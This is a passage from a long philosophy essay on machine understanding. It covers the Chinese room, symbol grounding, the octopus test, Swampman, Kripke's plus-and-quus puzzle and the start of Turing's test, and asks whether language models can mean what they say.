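In 1991 Fodor went further and argued that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, with nobody in between. The operator would then not be running the program. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had received. By Fodor's new standard, Turing's paper machine would not run a chess program, although Turing designed it for a human to carry out. A defender of the robot does better to say that the operator is a good link but needn't understand what passes through him.

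The philosopher Tim Crane argued in 1991 that even the operator would before long realize what the symbols meant if he acted in the world of Chinese people as well as memorizing the rules. This is plausible only if he can notice which symbols go with which things. Searle's operator can't, because he doesn't know that any of his symbols come from a camera.

### Meaning from outside the head

The robot reply relies on externalism, the view that what a mental state is about depends partly on how it is connected to things outside the head. In a simple version, a system has the concept of a hamburger if it uses one of its states to represent hamburgers and hamburgers cause that state in an appropriate way. A brain, a computer or a system of water pipes could have such a state.

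In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a brain in a vat whose experiences all come from a computer simulating a world. The brain might produce sentences that sound like English, but Putnam argued that its word "vat" would not refer to vats, because it has never encountered one. Externalism therefore excludes an isolated human brain for the same reason it excludes a room that handles only text, so it is not a disguised preference for biology.

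Searle never accepted externalism. He wrote in 1989 that formal symbols have no meaning "except insofar as someone outside the system gives it to them". The Stanford Encyclopedia offers a photograph of Turing as a counterexample. The photograph is of Turing because of how the camera produced it, regardless of how anyone interprets it, and a viewer who takes it for a picture of somebody else is mistaken.

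But the photograph understands nothing about Turing, so a causal connection can settle what something is about without providing any understanding. Externalists therefore also have to say how the system uses the states that the connection produces. Georges Rey tried to do this in 2002 by sketching what he called "a modest mind". It perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and its picture of the world, and translates natural language into and out of its own internal representations. Rey argued that to explain its behaviour, we would have to attribute to it the same mental states that explain a normal Chinese speaker's behaviour.

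Connection to the world is easy to check with the tray of a hamburger, a pie and a sandwich, as long as the system has some way of seeing the tray. The text-only room fails this test, but a robot controlled by a program could pass, so this criterion doesn't exclude rule-following systems as such.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Stevan Harnad, Searle's ally against the systems reply, turned the missing connection into a research problem in 1990. As *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts, he asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could be part of the system "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where a beginner who looks up a word finds only more words to look up.

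A small English dictionary shows what would help. The table below defines five words. Suppose a learner doesn't know these five but knows every other word in the definitions, and can learn a word from its definition only if she already knows all the words in that definition.

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| Hamburger | Minced beef in bread |
| Beef | Meat from a cow |
| Cow | An animal that farmers keep for beef |
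| Bread | Baked flour |
| Flour | A powder that people bake into bread |

Suppose someone doesn't know the words "beef", "cow", "bread", "flour" and "hamburger", and has only a dictionary to learn them from. If "beef" and "cow" are each defined using the other, "bread" and "flour" are too, and "hamburger" is defined using both pairs, she can't learn any of the five. But if someone shows her a cow and a loaf of bread, she can work out "beef" and "flour", and then "hamburger", although she has never seen one. In general, she has to learn at least one word in every such circle by some means other than a definition. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, examines how large this starting vocabulary must be for a whole dictionary. It concludes that people learn these starting words "almost certainly" through the ability to pick out what they refer to,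 using the senses and action.

Harnad's criterion therefore requires a system to encounter only some of the things it can talk about, enough to get started. He thought two sorts of nonsymbolic representation would provide this start. One copies how things appear to the senses, and the other records the features that all members of a category share, such as those that let people tell hamburgers from pies.

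Harnad's criticism was also narrower than Searle's. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, it applies only to programs that handle symbols by explicit rules, while Searle's also applies to neural networks. Harnad was hopeful about a solution that combined the two. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) reads Searle himself as setting the task of explaining how a system can understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not. Anyone who takes on that task can accept the operator's claim that he doesn't understand Chinese.

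### Rapaport and links among symbols

In a theory he calls "syntactic semantics", the computer scientist William Rapaport denies that symbols need anything outside the system. Semantics is usually taken to be the study of how symbols relate to their meanings. Rapaport argues in *Syntactic Semantics* that it becomes syntax once the meanings are counted in with the symbols, because syntax is the study of relations among the members of a single collection. He also argues that understanding can rest on such relations. People understand one subject in terms of another that they already understand, and this has to stop somewhere. In his view, it stops when they understand a subject in terms of itself, by knowing how its parts are related.

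Suppose you connect the word "hamburger" with a memory of how one looks and tastes. The word and the memory are both states of your brain, so the link between them is inside your head. If understanding consists of such links, a computer could have it too. Rapaport can therefore agree with Searle that the camera supplies only more symbols, and reply that people, too, get only more symbols, suitably linked.

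In *How Helen Keller Used Syntactic Semantics to Escape from a Chinese Room* (2006), Rapaport tries to support this with a real case. Keller grew up deaf and blind, in what he considers a sort of Chinese room, and still learned to communicate, which she credited to her discovery that everything has a name. Rapaport argues that a computer could come to understand language in the same way. But Keller could touch, taste and smell. By her own account, she made her discovery at a pump, when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Her case is therefore a strong example of grounding in Harnad's sense. Rapaport can answer that the feeling of the water was itself one more state inside Keller, but this doesn't show that she could have made the discovery without the water.

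Jahren (1990), in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, objected that Rapaport's arguments against Searle convince only readers who already accept strong AI. The objection is partly fair, because Searle used "syntax" for symbols that mean nothing to whoever handles them. Rapaport's collection includes the meanings from the start, so showing that relations within it are enough for understanding doesn't show that Searle's meaningless symbols are enough.

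Links among a system's symbols also can't always settle what the symbols refer to. Suppose a restaurant chain has two identical branches, and on the same evening a man storms out of each. A story that describes only what happened fits both men equally well, and more description of the same kind won't help. The story is about one man rather than the other because of who the writer was watching. Some philosophers, including Ned Block in 1986, have therefore combined the two theories, making meaning depend partly on a symbol's links to other symbols and partly on its connections to the world. Links among symbols might still amount to understanding, though, since a reader can follow the restaurant story without knowing which branch it is about.

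### Language models and the octopus

These arguments returned when developers began training language models on huge amounts of text. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that such a model learns by predicting the next word, and that it represents words as lists of numbers that depend on the contexts in which people use them. This relies on the idea that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Rapaport considers this a promising way to acquire meanings. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) sides with Harnad, stating that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols because the meanings of many words lie in people's experience of the world.

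A textbook chapter by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, traces the dispute from Searle and Harnad to the "octopus test" that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed in 2020. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It can manage small talk but fails when the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, however large it becomes.

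Bender and Koller deny understanding to both the octopus and the language model because neither has had access to the things the words refer to. The octopus fails partly because it has never come across messages about bears. A model trained on much of the web has read a great deal about them, so it may well give good advice. But the argument doesn't depend on the octopus's failure, just as Searle's didn't depend on the mistakes that Schank's programs made.

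Van Duijn and colleagues describe several replies. In one, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. They pointed out that people don't learn words such as "justice", "prime number" or "quark" directly from perception either. This argument is more convincing for "prime number" than for "hamburger". It also overlooks that people learn such words using words they have already connected to the world, whereas a model trained only on text starts with none.

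In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offered a different reply. A person can refer to the Andromeda galaxy, or to the mathematician Peano, without ever having perceived either, because she belongs to a community in which those names have a history of use. Language models are trained on what such communities have written, so their words might inherit reference in the same way. Perhaps they do, but the word "hamburger" on a printed menu also inherits its reference, and nobody thinks the menu understands it. Inherited reference could therefore show that a model's answers are about hamburgers without showing that the model understands them.

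Neither side has persuaded the other. In a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Ellie Pavlick has argued that researchers should settle the question by examining what such models represent internally.

Many models are also no longer confined to text. Some take in images and sound, and some work as "agents", which can act, for example by running code, and respond to the results. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on how it uses the words "file" and "delete". This weakens the comparison with the octopus, which could only tap the cable. For these words, the agent arguably has what Harnad asked for, since it can find, open and destroy a file, though it has no such contact with hamburgers. The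 textbook adds that the feedback still reaches the model mostly as text, and that it has a lasting effect on the model only if developers use it for further training. Searle would regard this text as he regarded the symbols from the camera. As far as van Duijn and colleagues know, nobody has tested whether acting changes how models represent word meanings.

### A past of learning or selection

A cook who loses her sight, taste, smell and the use of her limbs still understands the word "hamburger", although she would now fail the test with the tray. If understanding depends on connection to the world, past connections must count. Some philosophers consider them essential.

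Fred Dretske held that states have genuine content only if natural selection or learning has produced them in the right way. Ruth Millikan developed a related theory based on biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, since animals today have hearts because pumping helped their ancestors survive. Millikan argued that what a mental state represents likewise depends on what earlier states of the same kind did that led to their being passed on.

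Theories of this kind can explain how a thought can be wrong. Suppose the diner sees a soya patty in a bun and thinks "hamburger". If a state is about whatever causes it, his thought is about both hamburgers and soya patties, and he hasn't made a mistake. On a historical theory, his thought is about hamburgers because of how he acquired it. As a child, he had a state that tended to occur when hamburgers were present, and because of that link, learning gave the state a part in controlling what he said and reached for. The state is still about hamburgers when a soya patty triggers it, so he is wrong.

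The philosopher Donald Davidson came up with the hardest case for such theories in 1987. He imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to Davidson's house, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that Swampman does not really recognize the friends, because he has never met them, and does not mean anything by the word "house", because he never learned it.

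If the lightning strikes Searle's diner instead, the copy goes on to the restaurant, orders a hamburger and complains that it is burnt. His brain has the material and organization of a human brain, and he behaves normally, but according to a strict historical theory he means nothing by "burnt". Many people find this hard to believe. A defender of the theory can reply that some ordinary distinctions also depend on history. Red, peeling skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, and a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. But people use understanding to explain what someone does, whereas nobody expects sunburn to explain anything that an identical rash from another cause would not. If the waiter tells the copy that the grill is broken, the copy will order a salad, apparently for the same reason the original would have.

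But the criterion isn't empty. Witnesses at the swamp could report what happened, and their reports would have consequences. Swampman will tell stories about a childhood he never had, just as the Chinese speaker the room seems to produce might describe a childhood in a Chengdu noodle shop that nobody had. History also explains why someone's answers are right. The original diner says "burnt" when food is burnt because he learned to, but the copy's first correct use of the word is a fluke. Anyone who knew only how the copy came about would have no reason to trust what he said until they had tested him.

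Requiring a certain history doesn't exclude rule-following systems as such either. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, because people do the adding with them. He thought that systems built by people would at best generally be like Swampman, with states that resemble mental states as counterfeit money resembles real money. But his theory apparently allows artificial systems to acquire the right history by learning. For example, a robot might grab things at random until trainers reward it only for fetching hamburgers. If one of its internal states comes to control its arm because that state correlates with hamburgers, the state has acquired its role in much the way that the diner's did. Swampman could start learning too, so he would be excluded only for a time.

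A language model has a past of this kind, since training keeps the changes that improve its predictions. It is less clear what its states have come to be about as a result. A sceptic will say they are about words, because training rewarded the model only for getting words right. A defender can answer that predicting the end of the hamburger story requires keeping track of whether the man ate, and that a state might have survived training because it kept track of this. Many models are also trained further using people's judgements of their answers. Schüle thinks this stage does little to change a model's grasp of meaning, but notes that Dimitri Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree. A historical theorist has a reason to side with Mollo and Millière, since the people judging the answers know what hamburgers are and can reward a model for true answers about them.

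Copying makes the theory's consequences stranger. When a company copies a trained model onto another computer, the copy has its states because of what they did in the original, so it can inherit their content. If a random number generator happened to produce the same model, digit for digit, that model's states would have no content under the theory, just as Swampman's have none. The two models would still give the same answers to every question, so knowing which was which would be of no further use to someone who had tested both.

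### The feeling of understanding

Swampman presumably has experiences. When he reads "hamburger" on the menu, it seems to him that he knows what the word means. Philosophers who base understanding on experience can therefore say that he understands, and many of them would still deny that the Chinese room does.

Searle came to hold a view of this kind. He distinguished the "original" intentionality of thoughts from the "derived" intentionality of written or spoken sentences, which are about things only because people interpret them. In his view, a state with original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. The philosopher Terry Horgan wrote in 2013 that this was "the real moral" of the Chinese room. Horgan defends phenomenal intentionality, the idea that some experiences are about things by their nature, and holds that genuine thought requires such experiences.

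You can hear the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat" as being about dinner or about a hungry bird. The sounds are the same, but switching between the meanings changes your experience. It's natural to describe this as experiencing the meaning, and the operator has no such experience when he reads Chinese. A functionalist will point out that the switch also changes what you are ready to do, such as picking up a fork or fetching some corn. So the example shows that meaning can make a difference to experience, but not that meaning depends on it.

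A criterion based on experience has content. Anyone can notice the difference between understanding and not understanding in their own experience, and can describe it without mentioning computers or the Chinese room. The criterion would also correctly exclude the actor who recites Finnish without knowing what it means.

But people's feeling of understanding often doesn't match what they can do. Many people are sure they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. If you say "hamburger" aloud thirty times, it may start to sound like a meaningless noise, but you can still order one. Daniel Tammet, who can recite thousands of digits of pi, reports that he experiences colours that reveal the next digit. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that unconscious processes in his brain may be producing both the digits and the colours, in which case the colours would not be how he knows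 the answer. After surgeons separate a patient's brain hemispheres, both halves show some comprehension of language but only one controls speech, so what the patient says about her own understanding may leave out some of it.

Horgan can accept all these cases. Believing that you understand is different from having an experience with meaning, and someone who has repeated a word too often may have lost only a sense of familiarity. Dennett accuses Searle of a similar confusion, between meaning and the awareness of meaning. Dennett argues that Searle showed at most that handling symbols doesn't produce the awareness.

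Searle's qualification "at least potentially" weakens his position. He needs it because a Chinese speaker who is fast asleep still understands Chinese, though she is presumably not experiencing what any Chinese words mean. She differs from someone who knows no Chinese in how her brain is organized and in what she could do and experience if she woke up. A functionalist can accept all of this and reject only the claim that the possible experience is essential.

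### Finding out about someone else's experience

People usually judge one another's experiences from what they say and do, and from the similarity of their bodies. A language model's reports about itself are much weaker evidence, because it has learned from text in which people describe their experiences, and it might produce similar descriptions whether or not it had experiences. In 2024, ChatGPT was asked whether it understood English words, and its answer was yes. Shortly afterwards it was asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, and its answer was that it "doesn't truly understand meaning in the human sense". At least one of these answers must be misleading, unless "understand" changed its meaning between them. Neither is good evidence about what, if anything, the model experiences. According to van Duijn and colleagues, researchers generally regard such reports as weak evidence,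 and there is no agreed way to measure consciousness from a model's internal representations.

This criterion also excludes rule-following systems as such only if none of them is conscious. Here too, Searle's story is evidence only about the operator. Ray Kurzweil imagined a hundred trillion people simulating the brain of a Chinese speaker, and argued that nobody could say this system wasn't conscious, because "we can't know the subjective experience of another entity". His argument gives no reason to think that the system is conscious.

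An observer can test whether a robot can pick out a hamburger by showing it a tray, and she can learn from its training records how it acquired the ability. But she has to infer whether it experiences the meaning of the word "hamburger" from outward signs or from what she finds inside it. Her own case is the only one in which she can check directly that such signs accompany experience, and the less a system resembles her, the less she can infer about it from that case.

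## What makes it true that anyone follows one rule and not another

Even an observer's own understanding may be less certain than it seems. When she reads "hamburger" on a menu, the word feels familiar, and she may picture a bun. But something must make it true that she means hamburgers by the word, and that she would be mistaken to use it for a pie. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) asked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) what this could be, and the American philosopher Saul Kripke (1940–2022) developed his remarks into an argument that no fact about a person makes it true that she means one thing rather than another. If the argument works, Searle's critics can say that he demands something of the Chinese room that no human could provide either.

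### The pupil who adds two

Wittgenstein imagines a pupil learning to write out series of numbers. At the order "+2" the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and he passes every test up to 1000. When his teacher asks him to continue beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She tells him to look at what he has done, but he can't see anything wrong and says that he went on in the same way. Showing him the old examples again doesn't help, because he got all of those right. Perhaps he naturally takes "+2" as an order to add 2 until he reaches 1000, then 4 until he reaches 2000, with the step growing by 2 at every further thousand.

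The teacher will protest that she meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. But she may never have thought about that step, and she certainly didn't think about all the others, such as 100036 after 100034. She can truthfully say that, if asked, she would have answered "1002". Wittgenstein didn't doubt this, but he compared it to saying that she would have jumped in after the pupil if he had fallen into the water. Such a claim describes what she would have done, rather than a thought that had already covered every step of the series.

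People sometimes seem to grasp a rule all at once. One man writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another, watching him, exclaims, "Now I can go on!" The second man may have tried out formulas until he found that *n*² + *n* − 1 gives these numbers, noticed that the differences between them are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just felt that it was easy. None of these events can be the understanding itself, since he could understand without any particular one of them, and the formula could also occur to someone who didn't know how to use it. Wittgenstein advised against thinking of understanding as a mental process at all. He thought of the exclamation as more a signal than a report on the man's state of mind, and other people judge whether the man used it rightly by what he goes on to do.

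Wittgenstein thought that circumstances mattered as well as answers, such as whether the man had learnt algebra, so his view does not fully support those who would judge the room by its answers. In another of his examples, a pupil who has had no reading lessons happens to make the right sound when he sees a printed word. His teacher says that it was an accident and he wasn't reading. If he then gets word after word right, she will say that he can read. Wittgenstein thought it made no sense to ask which word was the first he really read, because the change is in how the pupil responds to print in general.

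### Plus and quus

Kripke presented his argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) as the problem that Wittgenstein's remarks had raised for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that he did not endorse the argument.

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (The figure doesn't matter, since there is always some number you have never reached.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that you should have answered 5, because what you meant by "plus" in the past was not addition but a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

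- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5 in all other cases

By this definition, 20 quus 30 is 50, just as 20 plus 30 is, and the two functions agree on every sum you have ever done. But 68 plus 57 is 125, while 68 quus 57 is 5, because the numbers are not both below 57. If you meant quus by "plus" all along and want to use the word as you did before, you ought to say that 68 plus 57 is "5".

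The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, and he lets you remember everything you have ever done, thought or felt. Kripke agreed that the sceptic's suggestion was wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, some fact about you must make it false. That fact has to show that you meant plus and not quus, and why "125" is the answer you should give and not just the one you feel sure of.

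The same problem arises for other words. Let a "quamburger" be a hamburger sold before the year 2100 or a pie sold later. Everything the diner in Searle's story has correctly called a hamburger was also a quamburger, so his past use of "hamburger" doesn't show which of the two he means.

### Looking for the fact

The sceptic's doubt remains even if you learnt a general instruction and not just a list of answers. Suppose that to add *x* and *y*, you learnt to count out *x* marbles, then *y* more, push the two heaps together and count the result. With 68 and 57 marbles, this gives 125. But the sceptic can ask what you meant by "count". Perhaps you meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that a heap made from two others always comes to 5 if either of them had 57 or more marbles. If you explained "count" with a further instruction, he would reinterpret that too.

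A mental picture doesn't settle which rule someone is following either. Wittgenstein pointed out that someone who pictures a cube could apply the picture to a triangular prism by using an unusual method of projection. If he also pictures a diagram of the usual method, he could apply that diagram in more than one way too.

Searle argued that the rules in the ledger can't give symbols their meaning, and Kripke's sceptic argues the same about rules in a person's head. So if people have an advantage over the room, instructions stored in their minds can't be the reason. A special feeling can't be the reason either, because even if adding had an unmistakable feel, the feeling wouldn't make 125 the right answer and 5 the wrong one.

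Kripke also considered the idea that you work like an adding machine. But a real machine's parts can bend, break or melt, as Wittgenstein pointed out, and it can handle only so many digits. When a pocket calculator fails on a very long number, people say it has reached its limit, not that it was calculating some function like quus. They can say so because they know what its designers wanted it to do, but you had no designers. On a historical theory of content, natural selection or learning might take the designers' place, but your lessons never included a sum with numbers above 56.

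Plus is simpler than quus, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that this solves the puzzle. Adding works the same way when the numbers get big, so it is a more natural thing to mean than quadding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* reports two objections. The philosopher Paul Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that you know what you mean by "plus" without inferring it as the simplest explanation of your past behaviour. The second objection is less damaging, because Lewis was trying to explain what makes it true that you mean plus, not how you find out. But if naturalness can determine what a person means, it might also determine what a machine's symbols mean, so Lewis's solution gives no reason to exclude the room.

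### What you would have said

Many philosophers look for the answer in dispositions, which are tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, you might mean plus if you would give the sum when asked. On this view, you didn't mean quus, because you would have answered "125" at any time in the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this approach includes theories that base meaning on a symbol's role among other symbols or on its causal connections to things. So Kripke's objections to the dispositional approach also threaten the most popular explanations of how anyone, human or robot, means hamburgers by "hamburger".

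He had three main objections:

1. Your dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you had taken them in, so it isn't true that you would give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it matches plus for every number you could ever handle and gives 5 after that.
2. You may have a disposition to make mistakes. Smith, who always forgets to carry, answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. Most people would say that she means plus and gets it wrong. But if what she means is fixed by what she tends to answer, she means some other function and gets it right.
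3. Your dispositions determine what you *will* answer, whereas what you mean by "plus" determines what you *should* answer.

*The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian, 1989), a survey of the debate, makes this "should" less mysterious. If "green" means green, it applies correctly only to green things. Any theory of meaning has to allow for this, which is hard to do by listing what people would say, because people can be disposed to misuse a word.

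Simon Blackburn replied to the first objection that ordinary dispositions also extend to cases that will never arise. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian answered in 2015 that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, but you would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With a brain like that you could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody thinks this shows that you have the potential to be world champion.

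In 2020 Jared Warren tried to account for mistakes by counting only what people do in normal conditions, when they aren't drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals. On his account, you mean plus if, in those conditions, the proportion of your answers that differ from the correct sum approaches zero as you answer more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that you might still mean a function similar to quus and keep giving sums by mistake. But it is hard to imagine what evidence would count against that possibility. Warren could reasonably say that someone who keeps giving sums for a lifetime while sober and rested has done enough to mean plus.

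The problem is most serious for functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles. *Rule-Following and the Irreducibility of Intentional States* uses Kripke's third objection to argue that no such definition can work for states that are about something. If this is right, a complete account of the room's organization would not explain how it understood Chinese, and a complete account of which neurons cause which others to fire would not explain how a person did either.

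### Quine's rabbit

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) had already argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that facts about behaviour don't settle what people mean. A linguist studying an unknown language hears someone say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and she writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also parts of a rabbit and brief stages in a rabbit's life, and the word might stand for any of these. She can ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but she must first decide how to translate "same", and if she translates it differently, a different translation of "gavagai" will fit the answers. Quine concluded that conflicting translations could fit everything speakers would ever say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

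He thought this was also true of neighbours who share a language. The people outside the Chinese room could take its answers to be about hamburgers or about undetached parts of hamburgers, but they could do the same with one another's remarks. This kind of indeterminacy is therefore no reason to treat the room differently from the people outside it.

*Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* notes that Kripke saw analogies between Quine's work and Wittgenstein's argument. But Quine allowed only evidence from behaviour, so someone who is certain that she means rabbits by a word can reply that he has left out what goes on in her mind. Kripke's sceptic lets her cite anything she finds there, and asks how it makes her word stand for one thing and not another.

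### Agreement with other people

The solution that Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein accepts that there is no such fact about the speaker. It explains when people are justified in saying "Jones means plus", rather than what makes the sentence true. They are justified when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes are ordinary slips, not bizarre ones like 5. Attributing meaning in this way is useful because it helps people know whom they can deal with. A customer gives a grocer a slip that reads "five red apples", and the grocer counts aloud to five, handing over an apple at each number. As long as such exchanges go well, each can say that the other means five by "five".

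By this standard, Chinese speakers have good grounds for saying that the room means hamburger by the Chinese word, at least in conversation. The grocer also has to hand over the right fruit, which the text-only room can't do. But the operator's shape-matching doesn't weaken the speakers' grounds unless it produces answers they find bizarre.

Kripke's solution also implies that a Robinson Crusoe alone since birth could not follow a rule when considered in isolation. He would have nobody to disagree with him, so whatever seemed right to him would be right. Blackburn objected that the same is true of a community, because whatever seems right to everyone in it will be right, and its dispositions are finite too. Wright (1984) likewise concluded that the community does no better than a person with a private language where objective meaning is concerned. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker saw no reason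 why Crusoe couldn't develop a regular practice by himself. It is also odd to deny all facts about which rules people follow and then give them a rule about when to say that Jones means plus.

Andrea Guardo's *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* (2025) accepts more of the sceptic's conclusion. It drops the idea that words have correct uses and treats meaning as agreement between people's dispositions or, for someone alone, as the stability of her own. It therefore doesn't have to explain how dispositions could make an answer correct. The view has a serious drawback, because a community that shifted together from plus to quus would have made no mistake.

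### Meaning as a basic fact

Perhaps you simply mean plus, and the sceptic is wrong to expect this to consist in some more basic fact about you. Kripke called this proposal "desperate". He thought it left mysterious how a state of a finite mind could cover endlessly many sums, and how you could know that you were in it.

Boghossian nevertheless ended his survey by defending a view of this kind, on which facts about meaning are real but can't be reduced to other kinds of facts. John McDowell thinks the puzzle comes from assuming that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before anything can fit it or fail to fit it. Wittgenstein wrote that there is a way of grasping a rule "which is not an interpretation". People usually follow a signpost without working out what it means. They have learnt to go the way it points, and there is an established custom of using signposts.

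On this view, Searle could say that people mean things by their words even though nobody can explain how. But if meaning has no explanation in more basic terms, critics of the systems reply can't complain that nobody has explained how a man and a ledger could produce it. They need some other reason to think that meaning is absent from the room.

### Following and merely conforming

All your past sums conform equally well to the rules for plus and quus. Following a rule takes more than conforming to it. In *Rule-Following II*, Reiland describes it as acting in a way that seems both guided and constrained by something general. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity, but the law doesn't guide it the way a recipe guides a cook.

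Being guided by a rule is difficult to explain. Boghossian proposed in 2012 that a person is guided by a rule when she accepts it and her accepting it both causes and makes sense of what she does. But to act on the rule, she has to infer what it requires in the present case, and inferring also involves following rules. She would then need to infer what *those* rules require, and so on without end. Crispin Wright, who raised a related problem, concluded that in the most basic uses of language people aren't really guided by anything. Alexander Miller disagrees, arguing that someone trained in a practice can apply a rule directly, without inference.

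The operator is a very clear case of someone following rules. Wittgenstein describes a pupil who copies printed letters into handwriting by looking each one up in a table, so that anyone can see him using the rule. The operator uses his ledger in the same way, and if asked why he wrote a certain character, he can point to the line he followed. But the rules he follows are English instructions about shapes. He doesn't follow the rules for using Chinese words, although his answers conform to them. If a misprint in the ledger made him misuse the Chinese word for "hamburger", he would have no reason to object.

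A fluent speaker of Chinese would object at once. Yet she hardly ever consults a rule, and she couldn't state most of the rules her sentences conform to. If following a rule meant looking it up, the operator would follow rules better than she does. Hannah Ginsborg has suggested a standard that fits the speaker better. In her view, a person means something by a word if she is disposed to use it in certain ways and takes those uses to be appropriate, which she can do without first having a rule in mind.

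| Standard | Operator and the English instructions | Operator and Chinese | Whole system and Chinese | Fluent speaker and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers conform to the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consults stated rules | Yes | No | Only rules about shapes | Rarely |
| Has learnt from other users' corrections | Yes | No | Yes, if its program learns | Yes |
| Takes some uses to be appropriate and others not | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes |

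The whole system can revise an answer when corrected, and with a good enough program it would reject the claim that hamburgers are hats. These are outward signs of treating some uses as appropriate. But whether the system really takes those uses to be appropriate is much the same question as whether it understands, so Ginsborg's standard doesn't settle the dispute.

Searle could use an example from Wittgenstein in which two people yell and stamp their feet in a way that suitable rules could translate into a game of chess. Wittgenstein asks what right anyone would have to say that they were playing. The operator's work with his ledger is at least as unlike an ordinary conversation as yelling and stamping are unlike chess. But the room's answers need no special translation, because they are already in Chinese, and people outside can question, correct and rely on them.

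In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) gives a reason to deny that language models follow rules in the full sense, however capable they become. To make a commitment, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge what she says, impose sanctions and hold her to the consequences. When a model's answer is wrong, only humans bear responsibility for it. Fenoglio calls this criterion "positional" because it concerns a speaker's place in a practice, and holds that no behaviour could satisfy it.

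The criterion isn't empty, since anyone can find out whom people hold responsible. It also doesn't exclude systems because of what they are made of, since Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the required position. But responsibility is a poor guide to understanding. A castaway whom nobody will ever challenge again still understands her own language. And if a new law made an AI system answerable for its statements, the system's status would change, but it wouldn't understand any more than it did before.

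### A demand that people might fail too

Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word "insane and intolerable". It also undermines itself, because if it were true, the words that state it would mean nothing. So something is wrong with the argument about quus or with what the sceptic demands, though philosophers still disagree about what. The puzzle is therefore no reason to think that people don't understand one another.

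This affects Searle's complaint that neither the operator nor the whole system has any way to attach meanings to the Chinese symbols. He may have been asking for something inside the system that settles, for every possible use, what each symbol stands for. If so, nobody has yet found such a thing in a Chinese speaker either, so its absence can't distinguish the room from her. He could reply that people obviously mean things, whatever the explanation, and that this isn't obvious of the room. That is a good reason to be more confident about people, but it doesn't identify anything the room lacks.

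The puzzle doesn't help show that the room understands Chinese, either. Two systems might both lack the kind of inner fact the sceptic wants and still differ in ways that matter to understanding. The diner, unlike the room, has seen, smelled and eaten hamburgers, even if nothing in his head rules out quamburgers.

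## What right answers can show

No teacher can refute Kripke's sceptic, but teachers still find out which pupils understand addition by setting sums and marking the answers. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines in a similar way. Searle's operator passes Turing's test because Searle stipulates that he does. A real system has to produce the right answers itself, and how strongly they suggest understanding depends on how else the system could have produced them.

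### Turing's test

Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by asking whether machines can think, a question he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaced it with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to identify the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Most later writers use a simpler version, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and has to say which is the machine.

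Turing's claims for the game were fairly modest. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. This forecast about computers doesn't define thinking. He accepted that a machine might fail because it thought very differently from a person, so failure would prove little. But he saw no need to worry about that if some machine could play the game well, which he took to be good enough for practical purposes.

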